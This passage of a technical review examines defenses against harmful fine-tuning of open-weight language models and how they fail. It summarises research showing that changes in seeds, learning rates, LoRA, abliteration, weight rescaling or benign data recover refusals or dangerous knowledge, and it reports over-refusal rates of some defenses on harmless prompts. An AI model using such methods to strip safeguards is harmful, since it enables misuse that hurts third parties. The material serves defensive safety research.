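| Booster | 1.4 | 48.8 | 51.9 | 49.1 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 50.2 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

After five passes, the defenses look very different, and three look excellent. After a hundred, all five score between 51.9 and 59.4. The comparison includes no undefended model, so it can't show how much protection was left, but Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it.

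The last column shows that steps alone are a poor measure of the attacker's budget. In the one-weight example, the share of the distance to the harmful optimum that remains after $K$ steps is

$$(1-\eta c)^K \approx e^{-\eta c K}$$

when $\eta c$ is small. The learning rate $\eta$ and the number of steps $K$ enter only as a product, so multiplying either by ten has about the same effect. For four of the five defenses, five passes at ten times the learning rate gave a score within 2.3 points of fifty passes at the original rate. RepNoise was the exception, with a gap of 11 points. A developer who prepares for a certain number of steps has therefore prepared for much less if the attacker takes bigger ones. The attacker can't push this indefinitely, since *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, reports that very high learning rates ruined the quality of the model's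 text.

### Changing the seed, the settings or the data

Smaller changes to the attack can also reverse the conclusion about whether a defense works. Qi, Wei and colleagues showed this for RepNoise and TAR in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first circulated in December 2024). They attacked the defended models that the original researchers had published, mostly using kinds of attack that those researchers claimed the defenses could withstand.

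The original RepNoise test always presented the attack data in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but each came from a single run. *Representation Noising* had already reported the problem in an appendix. At the same learning rate, the defense survived three passes with one seed and failed after one pass with another.

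Qi and colleagues also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these failed completely and the third recovered only part of the model's biosecurity knowledge. In its best run, each attack raised accuracy above 60 percent, not far below the undefended model's 70.5 percent.

Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the results varied and found an error in their own tests. A software library had replaced their random seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in the simulated attacks, making them more similar to the simulation than intended. After they corrected this, TAR resisted consistently for 500 steps across five different data orders, and less predictably after that. According to Qi and colleagues, the original paper had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps.

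Random variation helps the attacker, who can discard the failures. If an attack works in 30 percent of runs, the chance that at least one of five independent runs works is $1-0.7^5$, or 83 percent. The random seed can also change which defense looks best. In Nguyen and colleagues' 20-pass attack, where lower scores are better, RepNoise beat BECON with the first seed, 15.7 to 27.5. BECON did better with the other two seeds, scoring 24.6 both times, while RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9.

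Qi and colleagues also ran the same attacks with a widely used training library instead of the original researchers' code. The attacks succeeded more consistently, and RepNoise became about as vulnerable as the undefended model. A modest change to the learning-rate schedule had a similar effect on TAR. They found that TAR produced extremely large gradients in the first few steps of the original attacks, which they suspect caused large, damaging updates to the weights. If so, much of TAR's resistance came from disrupting one way of starting a training run, and an attacker who trains more stably avoids most of that disruption.

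Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) also largely broke TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported this themselves, but it had little effect on their headline average because only 2 of the 28 attacks in that version of the paper used LoRA.

Changes to the fine-tuning data were the most revealing. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR largely regained its biosecurity knowledge when Qi and colleagues trained it on data its developers had wanted it to retain, which should have contained none of the knowledge they wanted removed. Neither dataset should have supplied the missing knowledge, so both defenses probably left it in the weights and only made it harder to access.

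Some defenses are more robust to a change in data. Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON in a fine-tuning service where 10 percent of the user's examples were harmful and came from a different collection than the one used to build the defense. Across three tasks, BECON's harmful score was 2.5 to 3.0, compared with 11.3 to 15.8 for ordinary safety training. These results are encouraging, but the attack was milder than one in which every example is harmful.

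A stronger test lets the attacker search for good settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine attacks to 21 models, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them TAR. For each combination of model and attack, they ran an automated search of 40 trials and kept the most harmful model that lost no more than 10 percent of the original's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every original model, at least one attack produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74.

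The nine attacks include some that manipulate the model's internal activations, so this result reflects both better settings and a wider choice of attacks. It still approximates the attacker's best response much more closely than a single run with fixed settings does. It also fits an observation by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found resistance to several hundred at most.

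### Attacks without fine-tuning

A defense against fine-tuning changes what happens when someone trains the model, but an attacker may not need to train it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against models defended with TAR or SEAM from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

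A different kind of attack violates the known-choice-set assumption more seriously than a longer training run does. A developer who underestimates the number of steps has still prepared for the right kind of attack, so some of the protection may carry over. Against a different kind, it may not carry over at all. Such a failure is less surprising if harmful knowledge stays in the weights, as Qi and colleagues' experiments suggest, because the attacker then only has to extract it. Preparing for one kind of attack can even make another easier, as when TAR's refusal training left the model more vulnerable to prompt attacks.

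### Simulating longer and more varied attacks

Developers could respond by simulating longer attacks or more kinds of attack. Zloczower and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence about whether this would work, since none of their six defenses simulates more than one step of fine-tuning. TAR provides better evidence, because it became more resistant both when its simulated attacks were longer and when a sequential attack was added.

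Zloczower and colleagues object that a developer can't rely on out-training an attacker who chooses a budget after release. But an attacker has no reason to keep fine-tuning once an alternative is cheaper, so a defense only has to last until breaking it costs as much as the attacker's best alternative. Tamirisa and colleagues, for instance, exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training compute, because those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

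Current defenses are far from that point if the alternative is training a comparable model from scratch. Zloczower and colleagues' full attack processed at most about 14 million tokens, while developers train models of this size on trillions. If the attacker can download a similar model with weaker safeguards, a defense can reach that point much more easily, but it also prevents less harm.

Simulating longer attacks takes a lot of compute. TAR's biosecurity training made 750 updates with a 64-step attack in each, or 48,000 simulated steps, and the resulting model reliably resisted about 500 steps of fine-tuning. If resistance grew in proportion to the length of the simulated attack, resisting 3,375 steps would require simulated attacks of about 430 steps, or more than 300,000 steps in total. A large company might be able to afford that, and would need to do it only once. But an attacker who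 succeeds once can share the resulting weights with others. Proportional growth is also not guaranteed, because Tamirisa and colleagues simulated at most 64 steps, and the error from leaving out the Jacobian grows with the length of the attack.

Simulating more kinds of attacks helps only if resistance carries over to attacks that weren't simulated. PATCHER's results suggest that it carries over more easily to longer attacks than to new data, since most of the benefit disappeared when the harmful examples came from an unfamiliar dataset. A developer could test this by leaving a whole family of attacks, such as all those that use LoRA, out of the simulation and checking whether the finished model resists them. To pass, the defense would have to hold even with the random seed that works best for the attacker, and without the loss of general accuracy that TAR caused.

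## What downstream users want and what it costs them

Even a developer who knows every possible attack can misjudge which one an attacker will use, because the choice depends on what the attacker wants. In a zero-sum game scored only on compliance, for example, a model that complies fully but writes gibberish would count as a complete win for the attacker.

Fine-tuning is usually a general-sum game, because the attacker and the developer both want a capable model, and the compute and time the attacker spends don't benefit the developer. The attacker may also have an outside option, such as another open model, that makes the effort pointless.

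### Attackers who need a capable model

*Decoy Direction Optimization* writes these payoffs into a capability-constrained Stackelberg game. The defender releases weights $\theta$, and the attacker chooses an attack $a$ from a list $\mathcal{A}$ to maximize

$$u_A(\theta,a) = A(\theta,a) - \lambda\,[\tau - U(\theta,a)]_+ - c(a)$$

$A$ is the attack success rate, $U$ is the attacked model's capability and $c$ is the cost of the attack. The bracket is the amount by which $U$ falls below a threshold $\tau$, or zero if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives to that shortfall. The defender wants a low $A$, a low defense cost and a released model whose capability stays above a separate floor. The game uses the pessimistic solution.

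The paper then defines deterrence. A defense is $(q,\tau)$-deterrent against the list $\mathcal{A}$ if

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}:\; U(\theta,a) \ge \tau} A(\theta,a) < q$$

In words, no listed attack that keeps capability at $\tau$ or above reaches a success rate of $q$. This definition leaves out the attacker's costs and treats the threshold as absolute.

The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two defenses. The paper's defense, DDO, plants decoy signals that mislead abliteration, while a rival called RepBend fine-tunes the model to change how it represents harmful requests internally. The researchers attacked both versions of Llama-3-8B with up to eight rounds of abliteration and measured capability after each round with MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10. An attacker can stop after any round, so the relevant number is the highest success rate among the rounds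 that meet the threshold:

| Lowest acceptable MT-Bench score | DDO (eight-group version) | RepBend |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 28% | 43% |
| 6.5 | 29% | 58% |
| 6.0 | 65% | 58% |

With $q$ at 50 percent, DDO deters an attacker who needs a score of 6.5 but not one who needs only 6.0, while RepBend deters neither.

The reversal comes from the fifth round alone, in which the success rate against DDO rose from 29 to 65 percent while the MT-Bench score fell from 6.98 to 6.17. A half-point difference in MT-Bench score is a weak basis for ranking defenses, since RepBend's score fell to 4.00 after the first round and then rose to 8.29 after the second, higher than before the attack.

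An attacker may not treat the threshold as absolute either. Suppose $\tau$ is 6.5 and extra rounds carry no penalty of their own. The fifth round raises the success rate by 0.36 but falls 0.33 points short of the threshold, so the attacker will take it unless $\lambda$ is above about 1.1. With a smaller $\lambda$, DDO meets the definition of deterrence at 6.5, but the attack still succeeds 65 percent of the time.

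The paper also gives a stopping rule, under which the attacker continues only if the next round's gain exceeds its added cost and capability penalty. This rule can make an attacker look weaker than it is. Between the third and fourth rounds, the success rate against DDO rose by only 1 point, so an attacker who looked one round ahead might stop there and miss the 36-point gain that followed. Since each round takes about two minutes on one A100, it is safer to assume that the attacker tries all eight rounds.

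Deterrence also depends on which attacks are available. Against a third defense, ReFAT, repeated abliteration never produced a model that scored above 4.40 on MT-Bench, so it was useless to anyone who needed a 6. But an automated weight-editing attack succeeded against ReFAT 85.3 percent of the time, and the researchers did not flag any loss of quality from it.

### Outside options

Let $u_0$ be the value of the attacker's outside option. The attacker will bother with that model only if

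$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} u_A(\theta,a) > u_0$$

For many purposes, $u_0$ is already high. *Decoy Direction Optimization* cites an audit that found more than 8,600 open-weight models with modified safety behavior and tens of millions of total downloads. On the undefended Llama-3-8B, one round of abliteration gave a success rate of 73 percent and an MT-Bench score of 7.47. Anyone who can still download the undefended model has no reason to attack either of the defended versions.

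A defense can therefore deter every attacker yet prevent almost no harm. The harm it prevents is the difference between the harm attackers would have done with an undefended release and the harm they do with the model they end up using. If their success rate would have been 73 percent with the undefended release and is 70 percent with a comparable model, even a perfect defense lowers it by only 3 percentage points. The case for a strong defense is better when the new model can do something dangerous that no available model can, but attackers will then also put more resources into breaking it.

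### Self-destruction as a threat

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD aim to make harmful training ruin the model, which amounts to building a threat into the weights. Threats often fail because the other side doubts that anyone will carry them out. Nobody has to decide to carry out this one, because the training itself causes the damage.

Self-destruction is a limited threat because an attacker who ruins one copy of the model can start again from the original file with a lower learning rate or different data. It therefore deters attackers only if every attack within their budget produces a model that is either too safe or too damaged to be useful to them. It should work better in a hosted fine-tuning service, where each failed attempt costs money and the provider can see it.

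Wang and colleagues tested SEAM with a rule much like the definition of deterrence, counting a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeded 10 percent while its average score on general tests stayed above 30 percent. The defended model scored 50.9 percent on those tests before any attack, so the 30 percent threshold is demanding for the defense. No attack in their main comparison met both conditions.

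Another of SEAM's results does meet both. It comes from a test of whether SEAM's protection transfers to attacks that use categories of harmful content its defensive training did not cover. At the lowest learning rate, the harmfulness score was 11.7 percent, much lower than the undefended model's 27.1, but the model kept most of its general ability, with a general score of 49.7. At the highest learning rate, the general score fell to 26.6 and the harmfulness score to zero. The threat of losing general ability is therefore strongest against reckless attackers who use high learning rates, and careful attackers are more likely to avoid it.

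SEAM also did not make the model collapse when the harmful training data was mixed with ordinary data. When 20 percent of the training examples were harmful, the model's general score stayed at 50.8 percent. Its harmfulness score was 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, so SEAM still protected it by resisting the harmful training. Wang and colleagues report that SEAM also withstood attackers who added an ordinary-task loss to their objective.

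*CTRAP* describes a collapse that intensifies as harmful training continues, so an attacker can also avoid it by saving the model at regular intervals and keeping the last useful version. Wang and colleagues found their collapsed model extremely difficult to restore, but an attacker with an intact copy has little need to try. Attacks that involve no fine-tuning, like those Kuo and colleagues used against SEAM, never trigger the collapse.

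### Users who mean no harm

Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in harmful answers, but they can weaken its refusals anyway, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2023. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little data this takes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on examples from Alpaca and tested it on a set of harmful requests and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25 percent:

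| Fine-tuning | Attack success rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that safety declines much more than general ability. But a loss of 14 points on MMLU is large, and a user who wanted a good assistant would probably discard that model. The last row is more worrying because the model works almost as well as before, so the user may never notice that it now complies with nearly half of harmful requests.

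More safety training before fine-tuning did not stop the model from complying with harmful requests afterward. Guo and colleagues used such training to prepare two versions that refused every harmful request in the test. After full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the two versions complied 59.6 and 85.7 percent of the time.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning weakens a model's safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations, among them that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, that it changes only a small part of the weights, and that fine-tuning pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior. Another theory is that the damage comes from a minority of examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the 100 examples with the least conflict, and the attack success rate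 still exceeded 52 percent in every case.

They think the model still recognizes harmful requests but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 percent of its original preference for refusing. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000.

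Whether this remedy works depends on what the follower wants. An ordinary user loses almost nothing by adding 50 safety examples and will probably do so if the developer supplies them, but an attacker will leave them out.

### Bargaining with specialists

Companies that adapt a model for a product are followers too, and they share an interest in its success with the developer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this as a bargain followed by two moves. A generalist and a specialist first agree that the generalist will receive a share $\delta$ of the revenue. The generalist then builds a model with performance $\alpha_0$, and the specialist raises it to $\alpha_1$. If revenue equals final performance and costs are quadratic, their payoffs are

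$$U_G = \delta\,\alpha_1 - c_0\,\alpha_0^2, \qquad U_D = (1-\delta)\,\alpha_1 - c_1(\alpha_1-\alpha_0)^2$$

The specialist's best response is to add $(1-\delta)/(2c_1)$ to whatever performance it receives. The generalist anticipates this and chooses $\alpha_0 = \delta/(2c_0)$.

A generalist that could dictate the revenue split might still give the specialist a share. With $c_0 = 2$ and $c_1 = 1$, the generalist earns 0.167 by keeping two thirds of the revenue, but only 0.125 by keeping all of it, because the specialist then adds nothing.

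If the two sides can't agree, each receives its outside option, called the disagreement payoff, which Laufer and colleagues usually set to zero. When there are many specialists, they find three kinds of behavior: contributors improve the model before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers don't use it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety and a regulator to the same researchers' earlier model. It shows that a weak safety requirement that applies only to specialists can make the final product less safe. In an example that uses the payoffs above with safety in place of performance, revenue is split evenly and both cost parameters equal 1. Without regulation, the generalist brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5.

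Now suppose the law requires specialists to reach 0.45. The generalist can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.45 anyway and still makes a small profit. The generalist's payoff rises from 0.188 to 0.225, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Requiring 0.3 from the generalist and 0.6 from the specialist instead raises safety from 0.5 to 0.6 and each side's payoff from 0.188 to 0.21, because each can now rely on the other's investment. The split is fixed in this example, but in the full model the two sides negotiate it after they learn the rules.

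In these models, a developer who expects responsible followers may leave the safety work to them. Nobody in the models wants a harmful product, so the results don't show how to stop an attacker.

### One release for several kinds of follower

A developer who publishes weights has to choose one model for ordinary users, specialists and attackers alike. A Bayesian Stackelberg game represents this with follower types. The leader doesn't know which type it will face, but it knows the probability $p_t$ of each type $t$ and what that type wants:

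$$\max_{x}\; \sum_t p_t\, F_t(x, y_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_t \in BR_t(x) \text{ for every } t$$

Each type responds differently to the same choice $x$, and the leader maximizes its average payoff across types. A leader who prepares for the worst type instead maximizes the lowest $F_t$ and ignores the types' probabilities.

The two approaches can recommend different defenses. Suppose the developer's payoff from each downstream user is as follows:

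| | Ordinary user | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Light defense** | 1 | −60 |
| **Heavy defense** | 0.8 | −50 |

A developer who considers only the worst type of user picks the heavy defense, because its payoff is −50 and the light defense's is −60. If 1 percent of users are attackers, though, the light defense has the higher average payoff, 0.39 compared with 0.29. The heavy defense's benefit outweighs what ordinary users lose only if attackers make up more than about 2 percent of users.

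If the heavy defense deters attackers, its average payoff depends on what they do next. If they give up, their entry becomes 0 and the average rises to 0.79. If they switch to another model and do the same harm there, their entry is −60 under either defense, and the heavy defense averages only 0.19.

Some published defenses stop a model from fully answering many harmless questions. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports results on 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a process in Linux. The undefended Llama-3-8B answered 94.8 percent of them in full. That fell to 60.4 percent with ReFAT and 20.8 percent with LAT, which trains the model against perturbed activations. LAT cut the success rate of standard abliteration from 85.1 to 6.8 percent, but it barely hindered the automated weight-editing attack, which still succeeded 82.3 percent of the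 time. Honest users may also respond by downloading a version with the refusals removed, which a game-theoretic model with fixed user types would miss.

This cost can be avoided. DDO answered 91.6 percent of the harmless prompts, and 99.2 percent after a further edit to reduce needless refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning, SEAM did about as well as the undefended model, scoring 94.4 versus 94.0 percent on sentiment classification and 17.3 versus 18.8 percent on mathematics problems.

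The average can mislead when one attacker can do enormous damage or share a broken model with everyone else. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 is an attacker, there are ten attackers, and the first to succeed can supply the other nine. The harm then depends mainly on whether the most capable attacker succeeds, which is a reason to prepare for the worst type even if this makes the model somewhat less useful to ordinary users. A company that hosts its model can avoid much of this trade-off by placing fewer restrictions on trusted customers.

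## Whether released weights can be made slow to retrain

A developer who can't stop attackers from retraining a released model to be harmful may still be able to slow them down enough that an outside option would take fewer resources. This works only if the delay holds against the fastest retraining method attackers can find.

### Counting the steps

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, measure delay as the number of updates an attack needs before its expected loss falls to a chosen target. For released weights $\theta$, an attack $a$ and a target loss $\varepsilon$, this time to target is

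$$\tau_\varepsilon(\theta,a) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_t)] \le \varepsilon\}$$

A developer who wants the longest guaranteed delay has to solve a worst-case problem over the attacker's choice set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\max_\theta\, \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\, \tau_\varepsilon(\theta,a)$$

The one-weight example, again with a step size times curvature of 0.1, shows how hard it is to gain time by starting further away. To get within 0.01 of the harmful optimum from a distance $D$, the attacker needs

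$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(D/0.01)}{-\ln 0.9} \right\rceil$$

steps, which is 44 for $D=1$ and 66 for $D=10$. Starting ten times further away adds only 22 steps, for the same reason that the attack's endpoint became so insensitive to the released weight. An attacker who is free to choose the step size needs one step from any distance, because a step size of $1/c$, where $c$ is the curvature, lands exactly on the optimum.

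That shortcut works because one weight has only one curvature. Suppose instead that there are two weights that don't interact, with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, and that each starts at a distance of 1 from its optimum. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for both, and if that step size is above 0.002, the first weight overshoots further with every step. Even with the best fixed step size, the attack takes 2,303 steps. An attacker who gives each weight its own step size again needs only one. Uneven curvature can therefore cause a long delay if the attacker can't correct for it.

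### Raising the curvature

An earlier paper from the same group, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, considers three ways to lengthen an attack. The developer could trap it in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks and hard to find, and noisy training can escape them. Moving the weights further from the harmful optimum has worked badly in practice, since a pretrained model already sits close to good solutions for most tasks. That leaves curvature. If the loss is convex and its curvature is at most $L$, the best gradient methods get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum in about

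$$\sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon}}$$

steps, where $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta_*$ the minimum. Raising $L$ by a factor of 10,000 multiplies this by 100. However, the formula gives a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger $L$ weakens a guarantee of fast training without proving that any particular attack is slow. With a single weight, more curvature causes no delay at all, because the attacker simply takes smaller steps.

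In a real network, training steps can become too small to change the weights, because computers store weights with limited precision. Many language models stop learning at learning rates below about one in a million. If the curvature is high enough, every learning rate large enough to change the model also makes training diverge.

The group's defense, SpecDef, is designed to create this situation. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by $\alpha$, then adds a layer after each matrix to shrink the same directions by $\alpha$. This raises the curvature of the model's loss without changing its outputs. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds. Even with $\alpha$ at a billion, the defended language model's benchmark scores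 changed by no more than 1 point.

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with earlier defenses by fine-tuning each model until it reached 60 percent accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, for at most 510 steps. The table gives the average number of steps at four learning rates, with the final accuracy in brackets where a model didn't reach 60 percent:

| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
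|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM (unlearning) | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| ELM with SpecDef, $\alpha$ = 10,000 | diverged by 10 | diverged by 10 | diverged by 10 | diverged by 10 |

TAR seems very effective at the lowest learning rate, where its accuracy barely moved from the initial 29.0 percent. At five times that rate, it lasted 126 steps. It still did better than every other defense in the table except SpecDef, and at the highest rate it took more than six times as many steps as the undefended model. Part of that gap arises because the undefended model already scored 48.2 percent before the attack. But ELM started even lower than TAR and needed only 20 steps, so TAR seems to slow the training itself by a factor of about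 three.

SpecDef's entries mean that the model's ability to predict ordinary text had collapsed within ten steps, not that the attacker had succeeded. Rosati and colleagues count this collapse as a success for the defense. SpecDef also held up against three optimizers that adjust for curvature, although the strongest, Muon, required a multiplier of about 100,000.

A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on harmful examples at the lowest learning rate, the undefended model took 293 steps to pass the 60 percent mark for harmfulness. With $\alpha$ at 1,000, the model took an average of 33 steps and ended up slightly more harmful. The larger singular values also enlarge the gradients, which speeds up training unless it diverges.

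SpecDef blocks benign fine-tuning as thoroughly as malicious fine-tuning. Its creators recommend it mainly for situations without an adversary, for example to keep users from removing safeguards by accident.

The defense provably can't provide much security against an adversary who understands it. Suppose a defended network has $n$ weight matrices and its largest singular value is $M$. For any whole number $k$, a network with at most $(k-1)n$ additional linear layers can compute the same outputs with a largest singular value of only $M^{1/k}$. If $M$ is a million, tripling the number of layers reduces the largest singular value to 100. The attacker's effort therefore grows in proportion to the size of the model, while the developer has to raise $\alpha$ exponentially to keep up.

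They also prove that, under fairly standard assumptions about the data and the activation functions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same. The result therefore applies to a class of defenses, including SpecDef. It doesn't cover defenses that change what the model knows or how much computation each step takes.

In a test on a language model with 360 million weights, applying SpecDef to every layer more than doubled the model's size. Restoring normal training then required making the defended model about 4 times larger for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for 10 million. In the last case, the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. This is little extra computation for a small model. A tenfold increase in the size of a model with hundreds of billions of weights would exclude many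 attackers, but not a well-funded one, and anyone using the model would also have to run the extra layers. SpecDef doesn't hide its changes, so an informed attacker may be able to restore normal training with less added computation.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

If attackers mostly recover knowledge that a defense has suppressed, the developer could keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) removed documents about biology that could help in making weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178, which removed about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A weaker version had a small classifier review the flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1 percent of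 the training compute, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The unfiltered model answered 52.8 percent of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly, and the strongly filtered one 39.9 percent. The scores were 43.2 and 34.7 percent without the questions that are easy to guess from the answer options alone.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biology papers for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as the best defenses applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid a rival defense, didn't restore the knowledge.

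They are careful about how much this proves. Each attack took about 34 GPU-hours (17 hours on two GPUs), while training one of these models takes about 15,600. An attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good training data may be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and questions. If so, counting steps leaves out most of an attacker's cost, and one attacker who publishes a good dataset lowers that cost for everyone else.

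Filtering also doesn't protect against knowledge that the attacker supplies. The filtered models did well on biosecurity questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. None of the defenses in the study, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such passages.

### Equal outputs and unequal training speeds

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues showed that the absence of harmful information can't guarantee a delay in retraining, even though it seems a natural explanation for the filtered models' resistance. They use mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another. If the removed dataset is an independent sample, filtering it out completely makes the mutual information between it and the weights zero. Ideal unlearning would do the same for the mutual information between the model's internal representation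 of a question and the correct answer.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why neither is enough. Its output for an input $x$ is $abx$, where $x$ is 1 or −1, and the attacker wants the output to equal $x$. If the developer releases the model with $a=0$, the output is always zero and reveals nothing about the right answer, whatever the value of $b$. Now let the attacker train only $a$, using the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Each step multiplies the remaining error, $1-ab$, by $1-\eta b^2$. With a step size of 0.1, the number of steps needed to bring the error down to 0.01 is:

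| Released weights | Output before the attack | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $a=0$, $b=1$ | always 0 | 44 |
| $a=0$, $b=0.1$ | always 0 | 4,603 |
| $a=0$, $b=0$ | always 0 | never |

All three models give identical outputs and contain no information about the task, yet they train at very different speeds. The delays are easy to remove. An attacker who notices that $b$ is 0.1 can multiply the step size by 100 and finish in 44 steps, and in the last case a small change to $b$ starts training. The first model reaches the target in a single update with a step size of 1, even if both weights are free to change. So the absence of information about the task can guarantee only that retraining takes at least one step.

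The October paper shows the same effect in a real network. The researchers attached a small trainable part to a frozen language model, Pythia-160M, and designed it so that changing an internal scale $s$ did not change the released model's outputs. At a fixed learning rate, the attack typically reached 70 percent accuracy on a news classification task after 1 update with $s=1$ and after 306 updates with $s=0.02$. With $s$ at 0.015 or below, it did not reach 70 percent within 500 updates. In theory, dividing the learning rate by $s^2$ cancels the difference exactly.

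They also prove that the order of the training data can change the time to target without changing the information in the weights. In their one-weight example, the order makes very little difference. With step sizes of 0.1 and the same tolerance as before, an attack takes 43 steps if the harmful example came last in training and 44 if fifty safe examples followed it.

### A second look at the filtered models

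Rosati and colleagues then returned to two of the Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the strongly filtered one. They rescaled some of the weights against each other in a way that leaves every output unchanged, much as one could double $a$ and halve $b$ in the example above. This takes a single pass over the weights and no training. They rescaled the filtered model to make it train faster and the unfiltered model to make it train more slowly, then fine-tuned all four versions for 293 updates:

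| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Median updates to 60% training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

After the change, the filtered model reached 69.3 percent training accuracy, about the same as the original unfiltered model's 68.9 percent. The slowed version of the unfiltered model took longer than the filtered model to reach 60 percent, even though it had seen all the dangerous documents. The researchers conclude that filtering may contribute little or nothing to tamper resistance once one accounts for such changes.

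Their experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It used three random seeds, which changed only the order of the data, and plain gradient descent at one learning rate. The attack trained on 1,173 of the WMDP questions, so part of the training accuracy reflects memorized answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained on biology papers instead. On the 100 questions held out from training, the sped-up filtered model still scored 6 points lower than the unfiltered one. With so few questions and runs, that gap could be noise or a real difference.

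The comparison is also uneven because the researchers sped up only the filtered model, even though by the paper's own reasoning a guarantee has to hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can reach. An unfiltered model with the same treatment might have been faster again.

The reanalysis does show that a measured delay can depend heavily on how the developer happens to have written down the weights. A better learning rate doesn't always remove this dependence. In a separate test with a very small BERT model that had unlearned two news categories, changing how the weights were written down cut the time to recover the categories from 280 steps to 25, even though the attacker could already pick the best of three learning rates. That result comes from one seed. O'Brien and colleagues had warned that other tampering attacks would probably extract more from their models than the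 ones they tried.

### Delays built in during pretraining

Filtering leaves the model's response to the missing subject to chance. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also train against the subject during pretraining. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step that raises the model's loss on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers from PubMed an attacker needs to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers, using whichever learning rate and schedule gets there first:

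| Model size (weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

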